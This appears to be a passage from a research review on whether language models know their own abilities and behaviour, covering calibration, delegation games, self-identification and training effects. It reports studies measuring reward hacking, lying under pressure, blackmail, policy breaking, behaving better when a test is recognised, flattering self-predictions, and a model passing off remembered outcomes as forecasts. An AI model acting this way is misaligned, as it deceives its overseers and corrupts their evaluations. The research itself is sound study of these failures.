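In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct submission earned \$1 and an incorrect one cost \$1. For every contract the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether it had passed, and the whole history stayed in the context window. The researchers ran 512 such sequences, one for every possible order of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks, so that half of all contracts were solvable. If a model accepts a share $a_S$ of the solvable contracts and a share $a_F$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

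$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a_S-a_F)$$

Accepting everything and declining everything both earn zero. A model with perfect foresight would accept half the contracts and earn 50 cents on average.

GPT-4.1 hardly learned from its failures. Its forecasts and acceptance rate barely changed from the first contract to the ninth, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more as they gained experience. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, even though it is generally more capable than several of them. No model fully corrected its forecasts. After repeatedly failing about half the time, all of them still predicted success rates above 50 percent.

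The models that earned more did so mostly by accepting contracts more cautiously. Over the nine contracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, and the other models that earned more improved theirs only slightly. A model can increase its profit without ranking the tasks any better. Suppose it at first accepts 95 percent of the solvable contracts and 90 percent of the unsolvable ones, for an expected profit of 2.5 cents. If it raises its cutoff until it accepts 65 percent of the solvable contracts and 35 percent of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit rises to 15 cents.

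The models' decisions did match their stated forecasts. For nearly every contract, a single cutoff at each level of accumulated profit predicted whether the model would accept. The cutoffs also let the researchers estimate how each model weighed losses against gains. A model at its cutoff $p_T$ is indifferent between accepting and declining, so if $w$ is its profit so far and $u$ is the value it places on money,

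$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

With $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$, the utility of losing a dollar is $-1$ for a model with no profit yet and a cutoff of 50 percent, and $-4$ if its cutoff is 80 percent. All the models were averse to risk, so a modest drop in their forecasts could lead them to decline many more contracts.

This calculation assumes that the stated probabilities match what the models expect, and Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that they might not. If a model gives an 80 percent chance of success for contracts it completes half the time, and declines any it rates lower, it may be averse to losses or it may be correcting for its own exaggeration, and its choices would look the same in either case.

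Some of the caution may also come from the instructions. The prompt included a statement that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident", and an instruction to be more judicious afterwards. GPT-4.1 received the same prompt and barely changed, so the instruction alone was not enough to make every model cautious.

The choice of tasks limits what the experiment can show about self-knowledge. The experiment drew its solvable contracts from 271 tasks that all the models in the original group had solved, and its unsolvable ones from 193 that all of them had failed. It left out the 676 tasks on which the models differed, so a model could do well just by recognising code that is hard for all of them.

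### Forecasts during long tasks

A model working through a long task gathers evidence about how it is going, so its forecasts of success should improve. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix a reported problem in a real software repository. They used ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and gave a new forecast after each call. After submitting its work, it estimated the chance that the fix was correct.

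All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so during the tasks. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident. Their AUROC rose early in the tasks and then fell below its starting point. The researchers attributed this to the Sonnet models quickly becoming confident on tasks they would go on to solve, which at first separated these tasks from the rest. Their confidence on the other tasks rose more slowly but kept rising until the gap closed. Several Sonnet models regained much of the AUROC they had lost when asked to reflect on the finished work.

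Final estimates were significantly better than first forecasts at separating successes from failures for only four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. The researchers had expected reasoning models to do better than the others, because their training should encourage them to notice and correct mistakes, but the reasoning models did about as well or worse.

Learning from failure seems to depend on clear feedback. The Sonnet models became more careful after being told that a submission had failed and what it had cost. During a long repair, they got no feedback on their progress, and their own activity seems to have raised their confidence whether or not it was working. GPT-4.1, by contrast, learned almost nothing from failed contracts but became better at telling its successes from its failures by the end of the long tasks.

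### Inferring confidence from choices

A stated percentage is still a self-report, and a model might produce a plausible number without drawing on any information about itself. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports by borrowing a method from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a hard trial. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. The prompt includes a record of the teammate's earlier answers, so the model can estimate how good the teammate is. The goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team, so the model should hand over the questions it would probably get wrong.

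Ackerman first gave each model the questions in an ordinary test. He then checked whether the models answered the questions they had got right in that test themselves, rather than delegating them. He used 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 factual ones, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. A model could delegate long or technical questions without using any information about its own abilities, so he controlled statistically for such cues, including topic, length and, for the science questions, how hard human experts found them.

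With these controls, many models still did better than chance at keeping the questions they could answer and delegating the rest, and newer models tended to do better than older ones. The effect was weak. The highest correlation between earlier success and the decision to answer was 0.3, and few models showed a clear effect on all four question sets. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, reports a similar maximum of 0.32 without the controls. If a model knew half the answers and delegated half the questions, a correlation of 0.32 would mean it made the right choice 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

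Earlier success is a rough measure of a model's confidence. For some models, Ackerman could instead use the probabilities they had assigned to the answer options in the ordinary test. The spread of these probabilities predicted the decision to delegate better than earlier success did, with correlations of up to almost 0.5. The models don't have access to these probabilities, which the last layer produces, but they may have access to a related signal earlier in the network. The top option's probability was not a very accurate measure of correctness, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75.

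As with the contracts, judging which questions are hard is a separate skill from judging how many to take on. Four OpenAI models each played with two sets of questions in two formats, and all but one case showed a significant bias towards answering rather than delegating. The bias was strongest in GPT-5 without extended reasoning. Some models were biased against delegating even to a teammate with a perfect record. The interim report found that Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often. These habits also appeared in a version of the game without a teammate, where the model could pass instead, so misjudging the teammate does not explain them. Ackerman suspects that some of them come from post-training.

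He used a second game to test whether a model can anticipate its own answer. In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question from the earlier test, reads that its previous answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one. The prompt doesn't show the previous answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said. Because any new prompt makes a model change some answers, Ackerman ran a neutral version in which the earlier response had been "lost in transmission". If the model changes a share $c_0$ of its answers in the neutral version and $c_1$ in the game, its score is

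$$\frac{c_1-c_0}{1-c_0}$$

A model that changes 20 percent of its answers in the neutral version and 40 percent in the game scores 0.25. Several recent models scored above zero, but the effect was again modest.

A model could also score above zero by answering more randomly. The interim report checked for this by looking at which option a model switched to. A random switch would land on the model's original second choice about a third of the time. GPT-4o moved to its second choice in 73 percent of its switches on factual questions and 44 percent on science questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also spread their probabilities less widely in the game than in the original test, so added randomness doesn't explain their scores. Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash spread theirs more widely, so randomness may account for part of their success.

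### Claims about what dates a model's knowledge covers

Models do not always claim too much. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell which past events they know about. This matters in finance, where researchers often evaluate a forecasting model by having it "predict" past events. Such a backtest doesn't measure forecasting ability if the model remembers what happened. Some researchers therefore ask the model when its knowledge ends, or tell it to answer as if it were living at an earlier date.

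The benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated facts about US economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. In one prompt, the model must pick the right value from three or four options. In another, every option appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value". The researchers measured knowledge on 1,340 of the facts. They left out the numerical ones that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure, and they adjusted the scoring of rate decisions because rates stay unchanged in most months. Guessing would score about 27 percent.

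GPT-5 answered 76 percent of these facts correctly but claimed to know only 38 percent. Of the facts it said it did not know, it got 61 percent right. The 38 percent figure covers all 2,226 facts, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two, but together the figures suggest that GPT-5 was nearly always right when it claimed to know a fact. If it claimed knowledge equally often on both sets of facts, it said it did not know 62 percent of them and got 61 percent of those right, which accounts for about 38 of the 76 points. The other 38 points must come from the 38 percent of facts it claimed to know.

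Whether GPT-5 was too modest depends on what "know" should mean. A person who is 61 percent sure of an inflation figure could reasonably say they don't know it, and the prompt told the model to choose "I do not know" in that case. A backtest needs a stricter standard, because even partial memory gives the model an unfair advantage. When GPT-5 chose "I do not know", it was still right 75 percent of the time about facts from the period its knowledge covered, compared with 33 percent for later facts. Removing only the facts a model claims to know would therefore leave much remembered information in the test.

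Qian and colleagues also compared the date after which a model's accuracy drops with the date after which its claims of knowledge drop. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance on questions about the period after mid-2021, but it kept claiming knowledge up to early 2023. Its developer gives December 2023 as the end of its training data. The same model can deny knowledge it has about one period and claim knowledge it lacks about another, so a single overall rate of claiming knowledge would hide both errors.

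When GPT-5 was told to assume that today was the last day of the month before the event, its claims to know the outcome in advance fell from 39 to 1 percent, but its accuracy stayed almost the same. GPT-5 was following the instruction, so the new claims hardly count as a failure of self-knowledge. However, it was still using what it remembered while presenting the results as predictions, and a researcher could not tell this from the output.

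### Low estimates of general ability

Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, reports that the newest models also underestimate their overall ability. He labels the work "quick experimental results", so the findings are preliminary. He asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they thought they were, without the operator's instructions that normally supply the name. They could give several guesses, each with a probability. The models identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier (such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or version.

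He also asked the models to estimate their score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores, although Fable 5.2 is one of the two models at the top of the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

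This seems to contradict the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found. The tendency may have changed between the models they tested, from 2024 and 2025, and those Variengien tested, from late 2026. But the models' age can't be the whole explanation, because opposite errors also appear within one generation. GPT-5 took on too many questions in Ackerman's game, while in FinDendro it denied knowing many facts it could identify, though the two studies used different versions of it.

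The two questions also require different knowledge. To place itself on the index, a model has to know how the scale works and what scores recent models get. If its training data end before those models came out, the highest scores it has read about belong to older models, and a guess based on them will be too low. Forecasting success on a coding problem requires no knowledge of other models' scores. Suppose a model solves half of a set of hard tasks, while a model from the previous year solves 30 percent. The new model can underestimate its general level by placing itself at the older model's level on the index, and still overestimate its chances on each task by putting them at 70 percent. A high rank also doesn't guarantee success at a particular job. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation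 expects of an employee. Giving the same recent models both kinds of question would show whether they underestimate their general level while overestimating their chances on single tasks.

Variengien then let models use the web and write code to test their own abilities, but their estimates of those abilities barely changed. Most of the small change came from models working out when their knowledge ended and inferring that they must be a model released later. Variengien suggests that outside evidence, such as descriptions of earlier models in the training data, may shape a model's picture of itself more than its own behaviour does.

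## Testing whether the account is about this model or about AI in general

If a model's picture of itself comes mostly from outside evidence, as Variengien suggests, that picture can be correct without any self-knowledge. AI assistants behave alike in many ways, and much of the text they learn from describes such assistants, so a model that repeats this general picture will often be right about itself.

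In a small experiment reported in *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, Schwitzgebel (2025) asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal ten times each, and 37 of the 40 answers were the octopus. A model that predicted "octopus" would usually have been right about both itself and the other three. When he asked for their second favourite first, the models usually named the octopus second and a crow or raven as their favourite. In ten of these conversations, he then asked how often the model would name the octopus as its favourite. Grok and ChatGPT answered 0 percent or close to it, and none of the models answered above 30 percent. Someone who had seen only the other three models' answers would have predicted the fourth model's answers better than it did.

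A test of self-knowledge therefore needs to compare the model's account of itself with alternatives that don't use that account. Researchers can ask the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you", check how well other models' answers about themselves fit this model, or predict this model's behaviour from the measured behaviour of others. If the model's own account fits no better than the answers about AI in general or the answers of other models, there is no reason to think it is specifically about this model. Predictions from measured behaviour are harder to beat. A model could know itself fairly well and still be less accurate than a prediction based on a good record of ten similar models, so this comparison mainly shows how much the models have in common.

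### Forecasts of success

Kadavath and colleagues tried an early version of these controls on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different pretraining text. They trained each model to estimate the probability that it knew the answer to a trivia question, then compared the estimates on questions that only one model got right. Model A's average estimate was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. The estimates did reflect something specific to each model, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

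The researchers also trained each model on the other's record. B predicted its own success better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but the two models predicted A's success equally well.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made the same swap with larger models and found no advantage for a model forecasting its own correctness. They trained Llama 3 70B to forecast whether it would answer questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Its forecasts were right 77.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.2 percent for Qwen2.5 72B, which was also trained to forecast Llama's correctness. These scores are weak evidence because Llama answers about 78 percent of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have worked about as well. The result was clearer when the forecaster could also read Llama's answer.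 Qwen then judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knows more of the correct ones.

The same comparison works for facts other than success. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models wrote a sentence at a high or low temperature and then judged which temperature had been used. Other models judged the temperature from the same prompt and sentence. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. A strange sentence suggests a high temperature to any reader, so a model can judge the temperature correctly without information about its own settings.

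### A test on nine kinds of behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar applied all three controls to how models behave. In their example with Llama 3.3 70B, sycophancy means giving up a correct answer because the user objects. The model answers 20 questions in each MMLU subject, and each time the user insists that a different option is right. The model's measured rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it abandons.

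The researchers then described this situation to Llama without showing it the questions, and asked in how many of 100 such cases it would switch. Llama answered 0 for every subject. For the subject Blandfort and Pawar use as an illustration, it also answered 0 when asked about a capable AI assistant instead of itself.

They scored each set of predictions $\hat y_i$ against the measured rates $y_i$ with the Pearson correlation,

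$$r=\frac{\sum_i(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})^2\,\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates and 0 if there is no linear relationship. A prediction that never varies has no defined correlation, so Llama's constant 0 percent counts as zero. When Llama saw the exact test questions and predicted its own outcome on each, the correlation was +0.20. The average measured rate of the other models, which requires no answer from Llama at all, reached +0.37.

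The full study covers nine evaluations. Besides sycophancy, they measure demographic bias, exam performance, reward hacking (choosing an answer the model believes is wrong in order to earn more points), misuse of tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail when the model's goals are threatened. The other two come from a single simulation in which the model works as an airline agent, and they count how often it breaks company policy and how often it hands the customer to a human. The study has twelve model entries, drawn from nine models. Six are small or mid-sized and appear once. The other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each appear twice, with reasoning off and with low-effort reasoning.

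The measured rates are noisy. If a model's true rate is 30 percent, a rate measured on 20 questions will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, so even a perfect predictor could not reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements to estimate the highest correlation possible given this noise, or the "noise ceiling". They dropped combinations of model and evaluation where the noise was too large or the behaviour never varied, which left 93 of 108. They chose their prompts on one part of the data, wrote down their main claims, and then scored the rest (the frozen test split) once.

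### Whose behaviour the answers describe

The table gives the average correlations on the test split.

| What the model sees | Question about itself | Question about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The other models' average measured behaviour reached +0.53.

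Showing the model the test items improved its predictions, but asking it about itself rather than about AI in general did not. When the model could see the items, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two questions ran from 0.10 in favour of the general question to 0.03 in favour of the question about the model.

This comparison may be flawed because a model asked about AI in general might imagine what it would do itself, especially since the original prompts described the situation to "you" even when the final question was about other agents. Blandfort and Pawar checked this on the six smaller models by rewriting the description in the third person. The two questions still did about equally well, at +0.37 and +0.38.

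The test items stayed the same, though, and reading one may lead a model to work out its own answer no matter whom it is asked about. One sign of this is that when a model saw exam questions and predicted how another, named model would do, its predictions fitted its own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). A model's answer to the general question may therefore contain some information about that model itself.

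Another comparison avoids this problem by checking whether a model's predictions about itself fit its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. When models could see the exact items, their predictions correlated at +0.27 with their own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour, an advantage of only 0.02. On the data used to choose prompts, the advantage looked much larger on two evaluations, at +0.21 for misuse under pressure and +0.17 for exam performance, but on the test split it fell to −0.11 and +0.03.

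Even a large self-advantage would be hard to interpret. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and a model is most similar to itself. The same argument applies to *Looking Inward* (2024), where models trained to predict their own behaviour on simple tasks did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour.

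The +0.35 in the table might suggest that other models know a model better than it knows itself, but averaging could produce the whole difference. If each of $k$ models' answers correlates with the target at $\rho$, and the answers are equally spread out and correlate with each other at $c$, their average correlates with the target at

$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

With $\rho=0.25$, $c=0.5$ and ten models, this is 0.34. No model needs special insight into the target, because averaging the models' answers cancels some of their errors.

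One result could reflect a little self-knowledge. When models could see the test items, their predictions about themselves correlated at +0.12 with the part of their behaviour that other models' rates did not explain, mostly because of the demographic bias and sycophancy tests. But a careful reading of the items could also produce this correlation. So Blandfort and Pawar took the difference between each model's answer about itself and its answer about AI in general, and compared it with how far the model's behaviour departed from the other models' average. If models used self-knowledge to answer the first-person question, these two differences should have been correlated. The correlation was −0.03 with the original wording and +0.05 with the third-person wording, and both intervals include zero.

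### How much there was to know

A failure to find self-knowledge means little if the models all behave the same way. To estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it, Blandfort and Pawar use the correlation $r_{\text{pool}}$ between its measured rates and the other models' average, together with the noise ceiling $c$:

$$\text{model-specific share}=1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

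If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, the other models account for 44 percent of the variation that is not noise, and the remaining 56 percent is specific to this model. That 56 percent is an upper limit on what the model could report, since it may be unable to put some of its peculiarities into words.

The share is about 0.04 for exam performance. The same subjects tend to be hard for different models, so forecasts made with perfect self-knowledge would be almost the same as forecasts based only on which subjects are hard. The lack of a self-advantage on this test is therefore very weak evidence that models lack self-knowledge.

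In the airline policy test, customers demand things that the company forbids, and models differ in which demands they give in to. The share on this test is about 0.97. A model that knew its own tendencies could have predicted its behaviour far better than it could from a general picture of AI, but the models' predictions about themselves reached only +0.01 from a description and +0.11 with the items.

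This result is more informative about self-knowledge, but it is not decisive. Each model's correlation is based on only seven tasks, so chance alone would typically move it by about 0.4 in either direction. The model also has only the start of a conversation that can run to 40 steps, so it might be able to predict how it responds to pressure but not how much pressure the customer will apply.

The demographic bias test may be the most informative. It has 33 conditions per model and gives the model everything that defines each case, and its model-specific share is 0.76. Five of the twelve entries were too noisy to use. For the other seven, the question about the model and the question about AI in general both reached +0.26.

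### Reading its own record

Models may do badly because they don't remember how they behaved in other conversations. Blandfort and Pawar made up for this by showing each model its measured rates on some conditions and asking it to predict the others. The average correlation was +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached +0.28.

Sonnet 4 might simply be better at reading records than some of the models in the study. To separate this skill from self-knowledge, the researchers had each of the six smaller models read its own record and the other five models' records. The models scored +0.24 when predicting their own behaviour and +0.25 when predicting the others', so the records were useful, but no more useful to the models they described.

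### The flattering shift

Asking in the first person had one consistent effect, which was to shift the models' predictions up or down overall. Correlation does not detect this, because it stays the same if every prediction drops by the same amount. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models predicted a rate for themselves that was on average 15 percentage points lower than the rate they predicted for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when the models could see the exact items. On exam performance, where a high rate means good performance, they rated themselves 7 points higher than AI in general, so they were not just giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them.

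Making the behaviour sound worse can further lower a model's predictions about itself. When the researchers explained that reward hacking meant picking a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction fell from 75 percent to 0, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44 percent to 8.

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, found a similar gap in what models say about feelings. They gave 41 models statements about distress and scored agreement from 0 to 1. The quarter of models least likely to claim such experiences scored 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a typical person, so their low scores as themselves did not come from an inability to produce the answers.

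In the replies that Blandfort and Pawar examined, a model asked what it would do tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", and answer exactly zero. When asked about AI in general, it estimated how often the behaviour occurs. The shift therefore need not come from an attempt to look good.

Asking a model about AI in general instead of about itself removes much of the average bias but doesn't make individual predictions more accurate. From a description alone, models' predictions were 19 points too low on average when the question was about themselves and 7 points too low when it was about AI in general. The average size of the error was 25 points for questions about themselves and 27 for questions about AI in general. On reward hacking, models predicted rates 31 points too high when asked about AI in general and 2 points too low when asked about themselves. The researchers added their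 analysis of the shift after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory.

### Whether stronger models know themselves better

The study doesn't establish whether self-knowledge improves with capability. On the four evaluations that allow a fair comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was 0.02 higher for the frontier models than for the smaller models. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so the study could have missed a real improvement. Across the twelve entries, higher exam scores were associated with better self-reports (correlation 0.48), but in a sample this small that could be due to chance.

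Blandfort and Pawar used only low-effort reasoning, and more effort might help. Reasoning improved two of the three frontier models' predictions about themselves. It also improved those two models' predictions about AI in general, which suggests that it improved their analysis of the test items rather than their self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar tested models as their developers supplied them, except in an experiment where they trained four models on the models' own behaviour.

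All nine evaluations use public material, so models may have read about the tests during training. That should make their behaviour easier for them to predict, which makes the weak results more striking. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in the scenarios that test for blackmail, corporate espionage and letting someone die, so there was no variation for them to predict. The study does not show whether they would behave as well outside a test.

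## Finding the causes in the training data and in post-training

If a model's account of itself is mostly an account of AI in general, it probably acquired that account in training. Comparing finished models from different companies is a poor way to check this, because they differ in pretraining text, fine-tuning examples and reward functions all at once. The most useful studies compare saved copies of one model before and after a stage of training, or train several models that differ in only one respect.

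### What pretraining text can teach

Pretraining text can describe ChatGPT, earlier versions of the model and computers from science fiction, but not the model being trained on it. A model with no other information about itself is therefore likely to describe itself as something older or as another company's product.

Models do sometimes give the wrong name for themselves, though usually not often. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* surveyed 190 models, asking questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages without any operator instructions. Each model gave 320 answers. About 60 percent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in under 1 percent of its answers. Most of the wrong names were ChatGPT or Claude. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found the same leaning when it asked ten models which model had written a text. They strongly favoured the GPT and Claude families,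 and only four ever named themselves. Users of chat products may rarely see a wrong name because, as *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found, the operator's instructions often supply the right one.

A model could pick up the wrong name in at least two ways. Its training data may mention ChatGPT so often that it associates "AI assistant" with "ChatGPT", or its developers may have trained it on another assistant's replies. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, an earlier survey of 102 models, considers both. It found the line "As ChatGPT, I should respond accordingly" in DeepSeek V3's reasoning, and it cites Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Training on one rival's replies should produce one consistent wrong name. Kimi K2.5 fits this, since nearly all its wrong answers are "Claude". Perceptron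 Mk1 gives a wrong name 88 percent of the time, but its answers are spread across more than a dozen identities, which looks more like having no settled identity. Neither pattern is proof, because a model could also settle on one wrong name from web text.

In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that misidentify themselves are copies of other models. Seven of the 27 models they studied misidentified themselves, but the outputs of these seven differed clearly from those of the models they identified themselves as, so Li and colleagues attributed the errors to hallucination. The comparison is good evidence that the seven weren't renamed copies, but much weaker evidence that they weren't trained on a rival's replies, because such training could transfer a name without making the two models' outputs alike.

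A model's answers about itself can also depend on the language of the question. Qwen2.5 models often gave the wrong name for themselves in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so only in Chinese. Developers may teach a model its name mainly in some languages, so that in others it relies on what it learned in pretraining, but nobody has tested this by changing the training data. The low estimates of general ability that Variengien found could have a similar cause.

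There is better evidence on what models expect an AI to do. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and a second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then told each model it was an AI assistant, described a situation, and had it choose between a safe action and a harmful one, such as making its successor loyal to itself.

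| Text about AI in pretraining | Harmful choices, topics in the synthetic documents | Harmful choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

These choices are closer to self-reports than to behaviour, since the model only picks what it would do. Some of the differences between models remained after identical post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 34 percent of the time, and the one trained with extra good examples chose it 9 percent of the time. The model trained with extra bad examples also chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text. So text about AI can shape what a model says it would do, but its effect after post-training is hard to predict. Tice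 and colleagues did not ask about abilities, but someone could run the same experiment with documents about what AI assistants can and can't do, and compare each model's claims with its performance.

### Fine-tuning on examples

Fine-tuning on examples has the same next-token objective as pretraining. Suppose the examples include many requests of one kind, and in a share $f$ of them the assistant replies "I can do that", while in the rest it replies "I can't". If the model gives "I can" probability $p$, its average loss is

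$$L(p)=-f\log p-(1-f)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=f$. The model's actual success rate appears nowhere in the formula. The model learns how often the assistant in the examples claimed the ability, and its own claims will be accurate only if someone matched the examples to its performance.

Training examples that answer a question with a fact the model never learned also give it practice in stating things it has no basis for. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of such examples. Models learned the new facts more slowly than facts that fitted what they already knew. As they learned the new facts, their tendency to give false answers to other questions rose linearly. The experiment was controlled, but it measured false answers rather than claims to know. A model with a habit of answering everything will probably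 also say "yes" when asked whether it knows the answer, but this is an inference.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, in which fine-tuned models gave unfamiliar questions the same kind of response that such questions had received in their fine-tuning examples. A model whose examples responded with specific facts makes one up, while a model whose examples responded with "I don't know" should say that instead. The paper also describes a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, who found that newly learned names became more likely as answers even in unrelated contexts.

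But fine-tuning on examples does not always worsen a model's calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared calibration after the first and last passes through the training data for 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure. Calibration got worse in 110 of them, about half, and only two of those changes were statistically significant.

### Preference training

In preference training, people or other models compare two replies and choose the better one. Developers either train a reward model to predict these choices and use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or train the language model directly on the pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO). Raters can see whether a reply sounds confident, but they usually can't see how often the model would get the question right.

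Even a small preference for confident wording can have a large effect. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting from its starting point $\pi_0$. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $R$ the reward, the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to add "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 5" to an answer, and the 9 gets $2\beta$ more reward. Training multiplies the odds of the 9 by $e^2$, about 7.4, so the model now gives it 88 percent of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong.

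Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, showed that reward models prefer replies that state high confidence. They took pairs of better and worse replies and added random confidence scores, either 7 to 10 or 0 to 3. When two copies of the same reply differed only in the score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even if the reply was the worse of its pair. The reward models' training data probably contained few such scores, and the models may have treated a 9 as a high grade for the reply. Either way, a model trained on these rewards would learn to give high confidence scores.

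Leng and colleagues also compared two models before and after preference training, one trained with reinforcement learning and the other with DPO. The models' stated confidence was spread across the scale before this training and mostly near the top afterwards. To test whether the reward model was the cause, they retrained it to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. Llama 3 8B's calibration error on maths problems was then 6.44 percentage points lower than with the ordinary reward model. Adding prompts that asked for confidence, while keeping the ordinary reward model, did not work as well. This is strong evidence that the reward model causes at least part of the overconfidence.

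The probabilities inside a model can also lose their calibration, and GPT-4 is the best-known case. According to Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI) — pre-RLHF vs post-RLHF calibration*, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before RLHF and worse calibrated after it. The formula for $L(p)$ suggests why a base model might do well here, since next-token training rewards probabilities that match frequencies. Preference training does not reward that match.

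Newer studies of open models mostly agree. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base version and the one fine-tuned only on examples were better calibrated. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Xie, Liu and Yao trained copies of Qwen3 4B in three ways on the same data, which included questions about whether an answer was correct. Fine-tuning on examples cut the average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, but DPO and a common form of reinforcement learning made the model's confidence less reliable. They measured the probability of an answer label or of "Yes", so their result doesn't directly concern stated percentages.

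*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports contrary evidence. Its post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration error and higher AUROC than their base versions at every size tested. The two Qwen3 results may be compatible, because Xie and colleagues started from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. A developer's full post-training could improve on the base model and still leave errors that more fine-tuning can fix. A base model may also score badly just because it handles the question format poorly. Liu and colleagues still list the effect of post-training on metacognition as an open question in their survey.

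Part of the disagreement may come from when researchers measure confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason. After it finished, its confidence was better at picking out correct lines of reasoning than that of any other model compared. The decision whether to delegate a task depends on the earlier, worse estimate.

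### Disclaimers learned by habit

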